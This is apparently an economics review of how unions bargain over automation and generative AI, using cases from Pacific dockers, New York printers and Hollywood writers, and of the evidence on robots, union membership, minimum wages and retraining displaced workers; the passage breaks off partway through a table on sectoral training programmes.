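The Pacific union accepts the machines but fights to keep the work around them. Dockers used to track cargo, plan how to load each ship and repair equipment. Computers and inland depots took over much of this work, which the union and employers had not foreseen when they made the 1960 agreement. In 2012 a few hundred clerks in Los Angeles and Long Beach went on strike to keep such work, and thousands of dockers refused to cross their picket lines. The strike affected about $1 billion of trade a day. By then many Pacific dockers earned more than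 $100,000 a year, partly because a small number of workers could stop so much trade.

### Jobs for life at New York's newspapers

In 1974, the union representing New York's newspaper printers let the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* replace typesetting machines with computers. In return, the papers promised lifetime jobs to the printers they already employed.

This was a stronger promise than the one on the Pacific docks. The dockers' benefits would have shrunk if the fund had run short, whereas the publishers had to keep paying every printer the computers displaced, however many there were. In an invented example, a paper employs 800 printers but needs only 200 once it has computers. If 5% of the printers leave each year and the paper replaces none of them, the number takes about 27 years to fall to 200. Such a publisher has good reason to pay printers to leave early.

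The guarantee applied only to its original holders. A young person who would have become a printer in 1980 had to find another trade, and the union had no new members to replace those who retired. A lifetime guarantee is about the most a union can win for people whose skill has lost its value, but it does not preserve the occupation.

### The Hollywood writers' agreements

Film and television writers were among the first to bargain over generative AI. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, reached an agreement with the studios in September 2023 that ended a 148-day strike, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). The guild's summary appeared on a news site under the headline Showbiz411's *A.I. Banned*, but the agreement did not ban AI. It did four main things:

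- AI cannot count as a writer, and what it produces cannot reduce a human writer's credit.
- A writer may use AI if the studio agrees, but a studio cannot require it.
- A studio must tell writers if material it gives them came from AI.
- The guild kept its right to argue that studios may not use writers' scripts to train AI.

The first of these rules is worth the most money. Writers earn more for an original screenplay than for revising someone else's. Without the rule, a studio could generate a poor first draft with AI in minutes, hire a writer to fix it and pay only for a rewrite. The agreement requires the studio to treat the writer as the first author, so the AI draft saves it much less.

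The rule protects what a writer earns on a job, but a studio can still commission fewer scripts. Staffing rules protect the number of jobs more directly. Some television series must employ at least two writers during production as well as the person in charge, much as the dockers' rules once fixed the number of men in the hold. The Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026) reports that the new agreement extends this requirement to more programmes.

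The 2026 agreement, which runs until May 2030, keeps all the AI terms from 2023 and adds one. If a studio licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system that produces new material, it must notify the guild in writing. The guild then has a right to discuss the licence, including payment for writers. The studio can refuse to pay, whereas the dockers had obtained a fixed sum in advance.

The guild had other priorities in 2026. Most minimum fees will rise by about 11% over the four years, and the union's health fund will receive at least $321 million more. The fund was in trouble partly because the industry had less work. The guild does not blame AI for the decline in work, but a union whose members are short of work has less bargaining power over other issues, including AI.

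### AI clauses in other contracts

Cazes (2023), in *Social dialogue and collective bargaining in the age of artificial intelligence*, found only a small number of agreements on AI in OECD countries, most of them negotiated by a few very active unions. There are many more now. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that the NewsGuild, which represents American journalists, has between 85 and 90 contracts with AI provisions.

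Some of these clauses bind employers. Management at the news site Politico introduced AI reporting tools without the union's permission, and the tools made errors. After the union took the case to arbitration, management dismantled the tools. Film studios need an actor's consent before replacing the actor with a digital replica. At ZeniMax, a Microsoft-owned video game company, management must notify the union and negotiate before introducing new AI tools, and under the contract AI should support workers, not replace them.

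The ZeniMax promise may be hard to enforce. Suppose a team of ten testers starts to use AI and finishes its work in half the time. The company could leave the next four vacancies unfilled without dismissing anyone, and it could still say that AI supported the six who remain. The printers' agreement avoided this problem for the people it covered because it guaranteed them a job for life instead of defining the purpose of a machine.

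The best figures on how common such clauses are come from *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026). They are based on an early 2025 survey of 1,634 American union members, which covered tools that monitor workers or help to manage them, but not AI that does the work itself.

| What members said about their contract | Share |
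|---|---|
| It has at least one clause on these tools | 38% |
| It requires notice of new tools | 23% |
| It requires the employer to explain how it will use the data | 18% |
| It lets workers correct the data | 12% |
| They did not know | 42% |

The true share could be well above or below 38%, because so many members did not know and others may have been wrong. Members with contracts from 2021 or earlier reported clauses more often (51%) than members with contracts from 2024 or 2025 (36%), and the share was lowest for contracts from 2022 (23%). Interest in AI grew greatly over this period, so the higher share among the oldest contracts suggests that errors affected the figures.

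Members who reported a technology clause in their contract were more likely to say that they understood the tools and had a say in how their employer used technology. Each additional clause was associated with about 0.2 points more agreement on a five-point scale, according to tables from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026). But a union strong enough to win a clause may give its members more influence anyway, and members who follow union affairs are more likely to know what is in the contract. Retail and manufacturing workers report a lot of monitoring, but their contracts were among the least likely to mention it.

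None of this measures jobs or pay. No study yet seems to have compared the employment or earnings of similar workers with and without an AI clause. Such a study would be hard to do well, because unions fight hardest for these clauses where they expect AI to do the most damage. If journalists with a clause lost more jobs than accountants without one, that would not mean the clause had failed.

### An experiment in three German firms

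One experiment has tested whether talking to workers about a new system can improve it. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, a study for the OECD, Milanez (2025) simulated software that manages workers and took it to three German manufacturing firms. Versions of the software differed in their effects on productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council members discussed the versions and agreed on a design they thought would keep the firm's productivity gains and improve the jobs.

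This is encouraging because it suggests that some bad features of such software do not help the firm, and that managers would drop them if somebody pointed them out. But the participants judged the productivity gains themselves, and no firm used the system they chose. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) therefore overstates the result in claiming that consultation "preserved productivity gains while improving job quality". Milanez would like larger tests in other industries and countries.

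The experiment also covers the easier kind of disagreement, since both sides can gain from a schedule that tires workers less without reducing output. If the choice is between employing 100 workers and 80, a better design may not help, and the result depends on bargaining power. In the works council study by Findeisen and colleagues, councils protected existing workers when robots arrived, but they had legal powers that German firms normally have to respect.

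### Danish pay bargaining

Hau (2026) argues in *Kompetencer, tempo og fordeling* that generative AI might also change unions' leverage in Denmark, where unions are strong but much of pay is set within firms. In the main private-sector bargaining area, sector agreements fix the whole wage for about 20% of employees, such as cleaners and slaughterhouse workers. For another 60%, they set a minimum, and local negotiators add to it for skill and performance. The last 20%, mostly white-collar staff, have agreements that contain no pay rates.

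Several experiments have found that AI helps inexperienced workers more than experienced ones on well-defined tasks. Hau thinks this could undermine pay based on differences in skill. In a hypothetical example, an experienced consultant earns 60,000 kroner a month and a new one 40,000, because the experienced one produces 50% more. With AI, the gap in output falls to 10%. The firm now has little reason to pay the experienced consultant 20,000 kroner more, or to pay for the training that used to create the difference.

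Lawyers, engineers and IT specialists are therefore in a weak position, because they are among the workers generative AI affects most and their collective agreements leave their pay almost entirely to local negotiation. A cleaner's wage depends much less on how AI changes skill differences. The United States has the same mismatch between exposure to AI and union protection. Axios reports that unions represent 4.4% of workers in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance, but 36% in education and libraries.

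The argument is plausible, but it leaves open whether the gap between the two consultants would close because the experienced one's pay falls to 44,000 kroner or because the new one's rises to 55,000. That depends on demand for consultants and on whether a union can push up the new consultant's pay. Unions have often tried to narrow pay gaps, so a smaller gap is not necessarily a defeat for them. The experiments mostly tested AI as an assistant, and software that does a whole task by itself could weaken both consultants' positions.

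Hau studied two policy documents rather than actual wage negotiations: a 2025 report from the Danish trade union confederation's AI panel and a 2023 paper from the Confederation of Danish Industry. The employers' paper makes 24 recommendations but never discusses how to share the gains from AI. The union panel hopes that AI will free up time for better work, but its report does not explain why an employer would use the time that way instead of cutting staff. Neither document discusses whether AI might weaken the unions' own bargaining position. On this evidence, Danish unions had not yet asked for anything like the dockers' fund.

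### Should more workers be able to bargain over AI?

Supporters of wider bargaining rights point out that few people have them. In November 2026 the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, published *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, which argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs and that unions let them act on this knowledge. The institute wants Congress to pass the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form a union. In Europe, Aloisi and De Stefano want a planned EU law, the Quality Jobs Act, to give workers a right to bargain over how firms design and introduce AI systems. They think consultation is too weak, because a firm can inform its staff shortly before it installs a system and then change nothing.

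BusinessEurope (2023), which represents European employers' federations, argued that unclear regulation keeps firms from adopting AI. It asked the European Commission to leave companies room to develop their own responsible uses of the technology, and preferred a code of ethical principles that employers and unions could revise over time.

The dock agreements give some support to both sides. On the Pacific coast, bargaining removed rules that had slowed the work for decades, so bargaining can speed up new technology as well as delay it. Employers knew in advance what the deal would cost and what they could do with their machines. But they were paying to remove restrictions that earlier bargaining had created, and after the deal a small group of dockers could still close the ports. Nor would a wider right to bargain by itself protect workers in the position of the "B" men. Unions would have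 to include freelancers, temporary staff and future recruits in their deals, and in most of these agreements they did not.

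## Do unions and job protection speed up automation, and does automation weaken unions?

Firms seem to automate more when labour becomes more expensive. The best evidence comes from studies of minimum wages. The evidence that unions have the same effect is weaker, and there is very little on job protection. Robots also seem to reduce union membership, mainly because jobs move from industries where many workers belong to a union to industries where few do. This makes it harder to tell whether unions protect workers from robots, as does the possibility that unions influenced which robots firms bought.

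### When does a robot pay for itself?

In an invented example, a robot costs €100,000 to buy and €5,000 a year to run, and does the work of one person. If employing that person costs the firm €25,000 a year, the robot saves €20,000 a year and pays for itself in five years. If a union agreement raises the cost of employing the person to €30,000 a year, the saving rises to €25,000 a year and the robot pays for itself in four years. A firm that wants its money back within four and a half years will buy the robot only under the union agreement.

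Job protection could slow automation or speed it up. Suppose the firm has to pay €20,000 to dismiss the worker. The robot then effectively costs €120,000 and takes 4.8 years to pay for itself even at the union wage, so the firm does not buy it. But if the firm is expanding and choosing between a robot and a new employee, the same rule favours the robot, because the firm might one day have to pay €20,000 to dismiss the employee. Strict dismissal rules may protect existing jobs while speeding up the automation of work that firms have not yet hired anyone to do.

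Belloc and colleagues studied small Italian firms and found that those large enough to face stricter dismissal rules were no more likely to have bought robots than those below the size limit. Other rules also changed at that limit, so the result may not reflect dismissal rules alone.

### The hold-up problem

A union can also affect investment through the hold-up problem, in which a firm buys a machine and its workers then demand a share of the earnings from it. Workers are in the strongest position when the firm cannot resell the machine, because a walkout could then cost the firm everything it paid.

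Suppose a machine costs €100,000 and brings in €130,000 over its life, after normal wages. The union can win a quarter of whatever the firm would lose in a walkout. (These numbers are also invented.)

| Type of machine | Firm's loss in a walkout | Union's gain | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs workers, firm can resell it at full price | €30,000 | €7,500 | €22,500 |
| Needs workers, has no resale value | €130,000 | €32,500 | −€2,500 |
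| Works without them | €0 | €0 | €30,000 |

A firm that foresees this will buy a machine that runs without workers, but not one that needs workers and has no resale value. Strong unions might therefore increase investment in robots while reducing investment in most other equipment.

The argument assumes that nobody left in an automated plant can stop production. The dockers who remained on the mechanised Pacific docks still could.

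### Robots in unionised industries and firms

American manufacturers use fewer robots per worker than manufacturers in most other rich countries, although robot prices differ little between large economies. In *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, Presidente (2022) used data on 35 OECD countries and 18 industries from 1993 to 2015 to test whether the hold-up problem could explain such differences.

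He needed to know which industries would lose most if production stopped, so he looked at the share of second-hand equipment in each American industry's investment. Where firms buy little used equipment, it is probably hard to resell. By this measure, sunk costs (costs a firm cannot recover) are highest in car making and chemicals and lowest in construction. If the hold-up argument is right, institutions that strengthen workers should be associated with more robots mainly in industries like car making.

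The table shows how many more robots per thousand workers firms bought each year where an institution was strong and the industry's sunk costs were one standard deviation above average. The average across all industries was about 0.5.

| Institution | Extra robots per thousand workers |
|---|---|
| Strong employee representation | +0.40 |
| Bargaining coverage | +0.27 |
| Labour rights in the constitution | +0.23 |
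| Union density | −0.08 |

The result for employee representation is statistically significant, and the results for coverage and constitutional rights are marginally significant. The result for union density, the measure most studies of unions and robots use, is not significant. Other investment followed the opposite pattern, as the theory predicts. In countries with constitutional labour rights, total investment per worker was about a quarter lower in industries with high sunk costs.

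Labour institutions explained up to a third of the differences in robot adoption in a separate comparison of 53 countries. This evidence is less convincing than the comparison of industries, because countries with strong labour institutions also differ in many other ways. The industry comparison avoids some of this problem by removing anything that affects all industries in a country equally, but for the same reason it cannot show the general effect of dismissal laws. Presidente accepts that his results do not prove cause and effect, and that other explanations are possible. For example, employee representatives may help firms to introduce robots, as Belloc and colleagues argue.

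Firm-level data give some support to the view that collective agreements encourage automation. Genz and Rademakers (2025) linked records of collective agreements in the Netherlands to firms' spending on automation. Firms with their own agreement invested more in automation than firms without one, and the economists suggest that higher labour costs were the reason. Employment also grew more slowly at firms that had started with their own agreement. But firms large enough to negotiate their own agreement may also be large enough to make good use of expensive machines. In Germany, plants with works councils were no more likely to adopt robots than similar plants without them.

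### Minimum wages and automatable jobs

Studying minimum wages comes closer to isolating the effect of labour costs, because workers on the minimum wage rarely have the power to demand a share of the profits from a machine. In *People versus machines*, Lordan and Neumark (2018) used differences in when American states raised their minimum wages between 1980 and 2015. They studied workers with no more than a high school education, and counted the most routine third of these workers' jobs as automatable.

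When the minimum wage rose by 10%, the share of these workers in automatable jobs fell by about 0.3 percentage points, from an average of 30%. In manufacturing it fell by about 0.7 points, from an average of 41%, and among manufacturing workers aged 40 or over it fell by 1.3 points. Both manufacturing estimates are only marginally statistically significant.

These workers might have moved to less routine jobs, so Lordan and Neumark also checked whether individuals still had a job a year later. A 10% rise in the minimum wage caused about 10 more job losses per 100,000 workers in automatable jobs than in other jobs. Among manufacturing workers aged 40 or over, the difference was about 240 per 100,000. The average effect is tiny, but it is larger for older factory workers, whom most minimum-wage research leaves out because it concentrates on teenagers.

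When the economists allowed each state to follow its own straight-line trend, most of their results for job shares were no longer statistically significant, although the estimates were generally similar in size. They argue that such trends are a poor check over 35 years. Their results for individuals don't have this problem, because they already allow for anything that affected a whole state in a given year.

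A more basic limitation is that the study measures jobs, not machines, so the result would look the same if factories responded to a higher minimum wage by moving routine work abroad. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors, tracks the machines directly, using records of robots that American manufacturing plants imported between 1992 and 2021. It compares similar firms on either side of state borders and finds that a 10% higher minimum wage increased robot adoption by about 8%. For example, if 2% of plants would otherwise have adopted robots, about 2.16% would do so after the increase.

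Fortune (2026) describes similar findings from three other countries. Medium and large firms in Turkey used more robots after the minimum wage rose by 33.5% in 2016. In China, a 10% rise in the minimum wage made firms more likely to adopt robots. When Germany introduced a minimum wage in 2015, plants with many workers in simple, routine manual jobs were the most likely to respond by adopting robots.

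These results are good evidence that higher wage floors lead to more robots. They do not show how many jobs those robots eliminated, which the American paper does not measure. A count of robots also leaves out equipment that makes low-paid workers more productive. Acemoglu argued in 2003 that wage floors could encourage investment in such equipment.

### Union membership where robots spread

Most of western Europe has no official figures on union density by region. Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025), in *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, therefore estimated it for 15 countries between 2002 and 2018. They used a survey to estimate the likelihood of union membership for each type of worker, such as doctors in the Paris region who are women in their thirties with a master's degree. They then used census data to count the workers of each type in each region. Their estimates closely matched the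 better regional figures available for Norway, Finland and the United Kingdom.

The economists calculated each region's robot exposure from the industries it had before robots became common. Their instrumental variables were worldwide advances in computing, such as the falling price of computers. These advances should matter most where robots could do much of the work.

A region's union density was about 0.18 percentage points lower when its exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher (about 17 robots per 100,000 workers). Agnolin and colleagues describe this as 34% of a standard deviation, which looks large because density varied very little between regions after they had allowed for national trends and lasting regional differences. Across the 15 countries, density was falling by about 0.38 points a year, so the effect equals roughly half a year of that decline.

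They think the main cause was jobs moving between industries. For example, a region might have 200 workers in car plants, half of them union members, and 800 in services, where one in ten is a member. The region then has 180 union members, a density of 18%. If robots move 20 jobs from the car plants to services, and workers in each industry remain as likely to be members as before, membership falls to 172 and density to 17.2%.

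The data fit this explanation. Industries that added more robots employed a shrinking share of the workforce, and the manufacturing industries with the most union members in 2002 later added the most robots. Within the industries that adopted robots, union density did not clearly fall. One likely reason is that European factories shrink mostly by hiring fewer people. Existing workers are more likely than new ones to be union members, so density in a factory can stay steady even while its union loses members.

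The Dutch firms may show a similar process. In the *Fiscal Studies* version of their study, Genz and Rademakers suggest that slower job growth at firms with their own agreements can contribute to the national decline in coverage. They had earlier reported that automation did not make firms more likely to leave their agreements.

However, the European study is a weak test of whether robots reduce union membership within industries. Its main estimates of union density assume that each type of worker follows the same trend in every region and industry of a country. A region can then depart from the national trend only if its mix of workers changes, so the method partly assumes its conclusion. The results were similar when the economists let trends differ between sectors, but the margin of error within industries is wide. An increase in robots of one standard deviation could have had any effect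 from reducing an industry's density by 1.1 percentage points to raising it by about as much.

In an article for IZA World of Labor, the economists wrote that union power would probably keep eroding because of how modern employment works, "not because workers are less interested in collective action". Their data, however, are not precise enough to rule out a loss of interest.

The regional effect also seems too large to come only from jobs moving between industries. A fall of 0.18 points means 180 fewer union members per 100,000 workers, or more than ten for each of the 17 robots. Dauth and colleagues estimated that each robot in Germany eliminated only about 1.7 manufacturing jobs. One possible explanation is that regions that added robots in one period had also added many earlier, so the estimate includes the effects of those earlier robots too.

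### Fewer reasons to join a union

In *Unions and robots*, Balcázar (2022) argues that automation also gives American workers less reason to join a union. A strike does less damage if machines can keep production going, so the union wins less for its members. Skilled workers may also lose interest because robots can make them more productive and raise what they could earn without a union, while unions tend to narrow the pay gap between them and less skilled workers.

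He estimated union membership in each congressional district between 2004 and 2014 from the reports that local unions must file with the government. He used robot adoption in Europe as an instrumental variable. One more robot per thousand workers reduced union membership in a district by about 700 but did not affect strikes or public-sector unions. Unions lost more members where more workers were skilled, which fits his theory. If unions had lost members only because robots replaced those workers, they should have lost more where more workers were unskilled.

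Robots also seem to have weakened unions' influence on the law. With one more robot per thousand workers, members of Congress were less likely to vote the way the main American union federation wanted. The fall is two percentage points in the paper's abstract and 1.3 in its introduction. Since legislators decide how easily workers can form a union and how high the minimum wage is, robots could change labour institutions even for workers who don't work near them.

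Kim's undergraduate thesis, *The Impact of Automation Risk on Union Membership* (2025), also found that robots reduced union membership within American industries, by about one percentage point for each additional robot per hundred workers. The thesis covers only 15 industries, so it is weak evidence. But there is a plausible reason the United States might differ from Europe. According to Balcázar, foreign carmakers such as Toyota and Hyundai opened highly automated American plants and strongly opposed unions there. As these plants grew, the share of car workers in unions would have fallen even if no worker at an older plant left the union.

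Automation can weaken workers' bargaining position even if the firm never buys a machine. Suppose a robot could do a worker's job for €32,000 a year. A union that would otherwise have demanded €35,000 might settle for €31,000 to keep the robot out. Pay is then €4,000 lower because of automation, but a study that counts robots would find no automation.

Leduc and Liu (2024), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, built the threat of automation into a model of the business cycle. In a boom, workers are hard to find and would normally win large pay rises, but firms also have more reason to automate, and this threat holds pay down. Because labour stays relatively cheap, firms hire more people than they otherwise would. In the model, pay therefore changes less over the cycle and unemployment changes more, which helps to explain why actual unemployment varies so much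 more than pay. The model does not show how much pay any group of workers has lost because of the threat.

### What two-way causation does to the estimates

If unions affect which robots firms buy, a researcher can mistake a difference between types of robot for an effect of unions on what each robot does. Suppose a robot bought to replace workers eliminates three jobs, and a robot bought to expand production creates one. Where unions are strong and pay is high, three in four robots replace workers, so the average robot eliminates two jobs. Where unions are weak, only one in four replaces workers, and the average robot has no effect on employment. The standard equation would then show that unions make robots more harmful, although unions didn't change what each robot did.

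Using robot adoption in other countries as an instrumental variable helps with this, because it does not depend on local unions. But local unions can still influence which firms respond to better robots and what kind they buy. In Germany, for instance, robots at plants with a works council were more likely to work behind a safety fence.

Even a correct estimate of how unions change the effect of each robot leaves out any extra robots that unions cause firms to buy. For example, if each robot pushes four workers into temporary jobs at a plant without a union but only three at a plant with one, the union reduces the harm per robot by a quarter. But if high union pay also leads the plant to buy 15 robots instead of 10, 45 workers end up in temporary jobs instead of 40.

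The effect of robots on union membership causes a different error. Suppose two towns start with a union density of 30% and install the same number of robots. Demand for one town's main product then collapses, so that town loses more jobs, and its density falls to 20% as union members leave. A researcher who measures density afterwards will see that the town with lower density lost more jobs, and may conclude that unions protect jobs. Measuring density before the robots arrive avoids this mistake, because both towns have the same density at that point.

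Lewandowski and Szymczak came close to doing this. But their study period begins in 2006, and European carmakers already had many robots by then, so those robots may have affected union density before the study began. The threat of automation may also have weakened unions before the robots came. The regions and industries where unions were strong at the start may have had other advantages, such as more profitable firms, that protected workers later.

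The effect of robots on union membership is probably too small to matter much in comparisons between countries. Union density in Lewandowski and Szymczak's sample ranges from under 8% to 58%, while Agnolin and colleagues measured effects of a fraction of a percentage point. The effect matters more in comparisons between similar regions. Without instrumental variables, Agnolin and colleagues' estimate of how much robots reduced density was less than half as large. They suggest that strong unions may have encouraged firms to automate, which would hide some of the fall in membership that robots caused. The difference could also be due to chance, because the margin of error of the larger estimate includes the smaller one.

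Unions' influence on which robots firms buy is harder to correct for, because measuring union density earlier does not reduce it. Researchers would need to know what each robot does and why the firm bought it, but the usual counts of robots by country and industry do not include firms' reasons.

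## Does training help workers whose jobs are automated?

Training helps, but some workers gain much more than others. When German firms reorganised, they moved some routine workers into better jobs, while many workers over 55 stopped working permanently. Among people who had already lost a job, public courses in Austria helped them find work sooner but lowered their pay in the next job, and an American retraining scheme raised earnings, but the gains disappeared within ten years. The longest-lasting gains come from American programmes that screen applicants, but these mostly serve low-income workers, whether or not they lost a job to automation.

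### Why would a firm pay to retrain anyone?

General skills, such as programming, are useful to other employers too. In a fully competitive labour market, a firm would not pay to teach them. Once trained, a worker could demand a wage equal to the value of their higher output or move to a firm that offered it, so the firm that paid for the training would not recover the cost. Yet many German firms pay for apprenticeships in trades that their competitors also need.

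In the late 1990s, Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke explained this with wage compression. Suppose a course raises a worker's output from €20 to €26 an hour and costs the firm €16,000. If the worker stays five years and works 1,600 hours a year, the course costs €2 for each hour worked.

| Hourly figures | Wage before | Wage after | Firm keeps before | Firm keeps after | Firm's gain after paying for the course |
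|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage equals output | €20 | €26 | €0 | €0 | −€2 |
| Wage is always €3 below output | €17 | €23 | €3 | €3 | −€2 |
| Compressed wages | €17 | €19 | €3 | €7 | +€2 |

The firm gains from the course only if output rises by more than the wage, as in Acemoglu's later theory about equipment. Low pay alone is not enough, because in the second row the worker still gets the whole increase in output. A minimum wage or collective agreement can keep the wage from rising as much as output. The same can happen when other employers cannot judge the training, since they will not offer much for it.

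The firm still loses its money if a rival hires the worker away, and it needs time to recover the cost. The firm in the last row earns an extra €4 an hour, or €6,400 a year, so the course pays for itself after two and a half years. That is soon enough if the worker is 45, but not if they will retire in two years.

### Who moved up in German firms

Battisti, Dustmann and Schönberg (2022), in *Technological and Organizational Change and the Careers of Workers*, studied what German firms did with workers whose jobs were disappearing. Every three years from 1995 to 2010, firms reported in a survey whether they had delegated decisions, introduced teamwork, set up units with their own accounts, or restructured departments. The economists counted these changes at West German firms with at least ten workers and used social security records to follow the workers, including those who left their firm.

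All four changes are forms of reorganisation, not new machines. Firms that made them also tended to invest in information technology, but the results cover reorganisation in general, and automation is only one reason firms reorganise.

The share of German workers in routine occupations fell from 41.6% in 1992 to 32.4% in 2010. At least 80% of that fall came from changes within firms, rather than from firms with many routine jobs closing or shrinking. The employer cutting routine jobs was therefore often also creating other jobs, which made retraining practical.

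Each change reduced the share of routine jobs in a firm by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points over three years. But the people who had held routine jobs were no more likely than others to be out of work three years later, and their earnings had not suffered. More of them had moved into abstract jobs, which involve analysis or planning. A warehouse worker might become a technician. Three-quarters of the extra moves were within the same firm.

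The effects were small, however. Each change led to about 1.5 extra moves into abstract jobs per 1,000 routine workers, while on average about 48 per 1,000 made such a move over three years. Over six years, most of the extra moves up were to other firms, and some workers moved down into manual jobs.

Firms that reorganised also trained more of their staff, though the increase was larger among those with an apprenticeship or degree than among the low-skilled. These figures cover whole firms, so they do not show whether the workers who moved up had received the training.

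The better evidence that training mattered comes from comparing firms. Reorganisation led to no extra moves up at firms without apprentices. It led to about 1.3 per 1,000 routine workers where apprentices made up 3% of staff, and about 5 per 1,000 where they made up 11%. A firm with many apprentices already has instructors, who can also teach adults. (If generative AI leads firms to cut training places, they might lose some of this ability.)

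The extra moves within firms also occurred only at firms that belonged to an employers' association, which usually means a collective agreement covers them. Battisti and colleagues credit the unions, which advise on training and run subsidised courses, but wage compression would produce the same result. Membership is also voluntary, so the firms that join may simply be those that plan further ahead. Still, the finding fits earlier evidence that plants with works councils trained more of their workers when they adopted robots.

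### Why older workers missed out

Each change pushed roughly 6 in every 1,000 routine workers aged 50 or over out of work, about four times the number of routine workers of all ages who moved up. The estimate is imprecise. Workers aged 50 to 54 could still move up within the firm, but those over 55 mostly left work. Few of them came back, so many had probably retired early.

Older workers in abstract jobs and older graduates were also more likely to stop working, so routine skills were not the only reason. Battisti and colleagues suggest that neither firms nor workers wanted to invest in skills they would use for only a few years, though older people may also find new skills harder to learn.

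*Firm training, automation, and wages* (2026) compared trained workers with similar untrained ones in the same occupations and industries. The data, described in an earlier version, *Training, Automation, and Wages* (2024), cover more than 90,000 workers in 37 industrialised countries. Trained workers did fewer tasks that machines could take over and earned more. These differences were about as large for older workers as for younger ones, which is some evidence that older workers can still learn.

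But firms choose whom to train, and they may choose older workers who are unusually adaptable or already do less routine work. Reweighting the untrained workers to resemble the trained ones corrects only for differences that the survey measured. The lower risk of automation explained just 15% of the gain in pay.

### Dutch unions and the search for a new job

In the Netherlands, unions also bargain over help for workers who have to leave. Industry-wide agreements finance training funds through a levy on firms' wage bills. A firm that plans large layoffs usually negotiates a "social plan" with the unions. The plan can include retraining, help finding a job, and pay during the search.

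Ten Berge, Lippenyi and colleagues (2020) found that Dutch workers were generally less likely to leave a firm that was adopting new technology, but workers over about 50 and those with more than about 12 years' service were more likely to leave. Union density in the industry did not seem to affect who left, perhaps because Dutch law already protects all permanent employees against dismissal.

Unions may have made more difference after a job ended. Dutch records cover about 1.6 million permanent jobs that ended between 2001 and 2014, all held by workers aged 30 or over. Workers who left a firm that had recently bought advanced machinery or software found new jobs at a rate about 5% lower than workers who left other firms. The gap was smaller in more unionised industries, even after allowing for differences in age, education and length of service. The last two columns of the table show the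 estimated chance of starting a new job.

| Industry | Union density | After leaving a firm with new technology | After leaving another firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail and business services | 12% | 51.5% | 53.5% |
| Energy and water | 35% | 50.2% | 50.0% |

The disadvantage of leaving a firm with new technology disappears in energy and water because people leaving other firms did worse in the more unionised industries. People leaving firms with new technology were slightly less likely to find a new job there than in retail. This pattern would make sense if social plans mainly helped people whose employers were reorganising, but retail and energy differ in many other ways too. The records also do not show who received training, or whether workers quit or lost their job.

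### Courses for unemployed Austrians

Employers have little to gain from retraining workers they have dismissed, so the state usually pays. Austria spent 0.44% of GDP on public training programmes in 2016, compared with 0.19% in Germany and 0.03% in the United States.

Schmidpeter and Winter-Ebmer (2019), in *Automation, Offshoring, and the Role of Public Policies*, followed 30,000 men and 30,000 women who were unemployed at some point between 2000 and 2013. They measured the risk of automation by how routine each person's last job had been. One standard deviation on this measure is roughly the difference between a construction worker and a customer service clerk. In 2000, men whose last job was one standard deviation more routine found work at an 8% lower rate. By 2014 the gap was 16%. For women it was about 15% throughout.

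Caseworkers decide who goes on a course, so a simple comparison of trained and untrained people would be misleading. The economists relied on timing. Jobseekers could not predict exactly when a course would start, so if they found work unusually quickly after it, regardless of how long they had already been unemployed, the course had probably helped. Most people in the data were unemployed several times, so the economists could also account for lasting differences in ability. The method would fail if people stopped looking for work while they waited for a course, but Austrians who turn down suitable jobs can lose their benefits, which discourages this.

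Training raised the rate at which men found work by about 75%, and women's rate by even more. But these figures exclude the time spent on the course, which averaged about three months. If a man would have needed another 210 days to find a job, and training raises his chance of finding one on any given day by 75%, he now needs about 120 days (210 ÷ 1.75). He saves 90 days of searching but spends about 90 on the course, so he starts work no sooner. Only people who would otherwise have searched for more than about 210 days get back to work earlier.

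In 2000, training helped people from routine jobs more than others, mainly because caseworkers sent them on courses sooner. It cut their unemployment by about 20%, compared with 15% for people from less routine jobs. This advantage shrank as caseworkers gave them less priority. For men, the courses also became less effective. The published version of the study, *Automation, unemployment, and the role of labor market training* (2021), again finds that training offset the effect of automation, but less over time.

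Training also lowered pay in the next job, and women who had taken a course left their new jobs at a rate about 11% higher than women who had not. Schmidpeter and Winter-Ebmer conclude that caseworkers cared more about placing people quickly than placing them well. Another possibility is that people who retrained had to start at the bottom of a new occupation, where pay might later rise. The data do not include the content of the courses or the occupation of the next job, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

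### Retraining after import competition in the United States

American studies track workers' earnings for longer. Trade Adjustment Assistance is a federal programme for people who lose their jobs to imports or because production moves abroad. It pays for up to three years of training and provides unemployment benefits during that time. Losing a job to a robot is not enough to qualify, so the programme's results show what retraining can do for displaced workers in general, not for those displaced by automation in particular.

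*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) compares the later earnings of about 300,000 laid-off workers. It relies on the fact that some government investigators approved more applications than others, so similar groups of workers could get different decisions depending on who handled their case.

Workers gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without the programme. A third of the gain came from higher pay and the rest from working more. But by the tenth year, the two groups were earning the same amount annually. Hyman estimates that the programme returned between 0% and 9.1% a year on its costs.

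Where unemployment was high, approved workers were also about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another area and 28 points more likely to change industry. Retraining may therefore be most useful where workers would otherwise wait for similar jobs to come back.

A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica found little benefit, but it compared participants with similar unemployed people who did not enrol and who may have had better job prospects that the data did not capture. Participants also finished their courses during or just after the Great Recession, and the evaluation followed them for only four years. It also found that only 25% to 45% of eligible workers took part, which limits how much even a good course can help displaced workers as a group.

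### Programmes that train for one industry

The strongest results come from sectoral programmes, which train people for jobs in one industry, such as health care or information technology, and work closely with its employers. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four evaluations with 6,465 participants. Each evaluation chose among suitable applicants by lottery, so those who got a place and those who didn't should have differed only by chance at the start.

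| Evaluation | Participants | Gain in earnings in year 2 | Later gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study | Low-income adults | 29% | Not measured |
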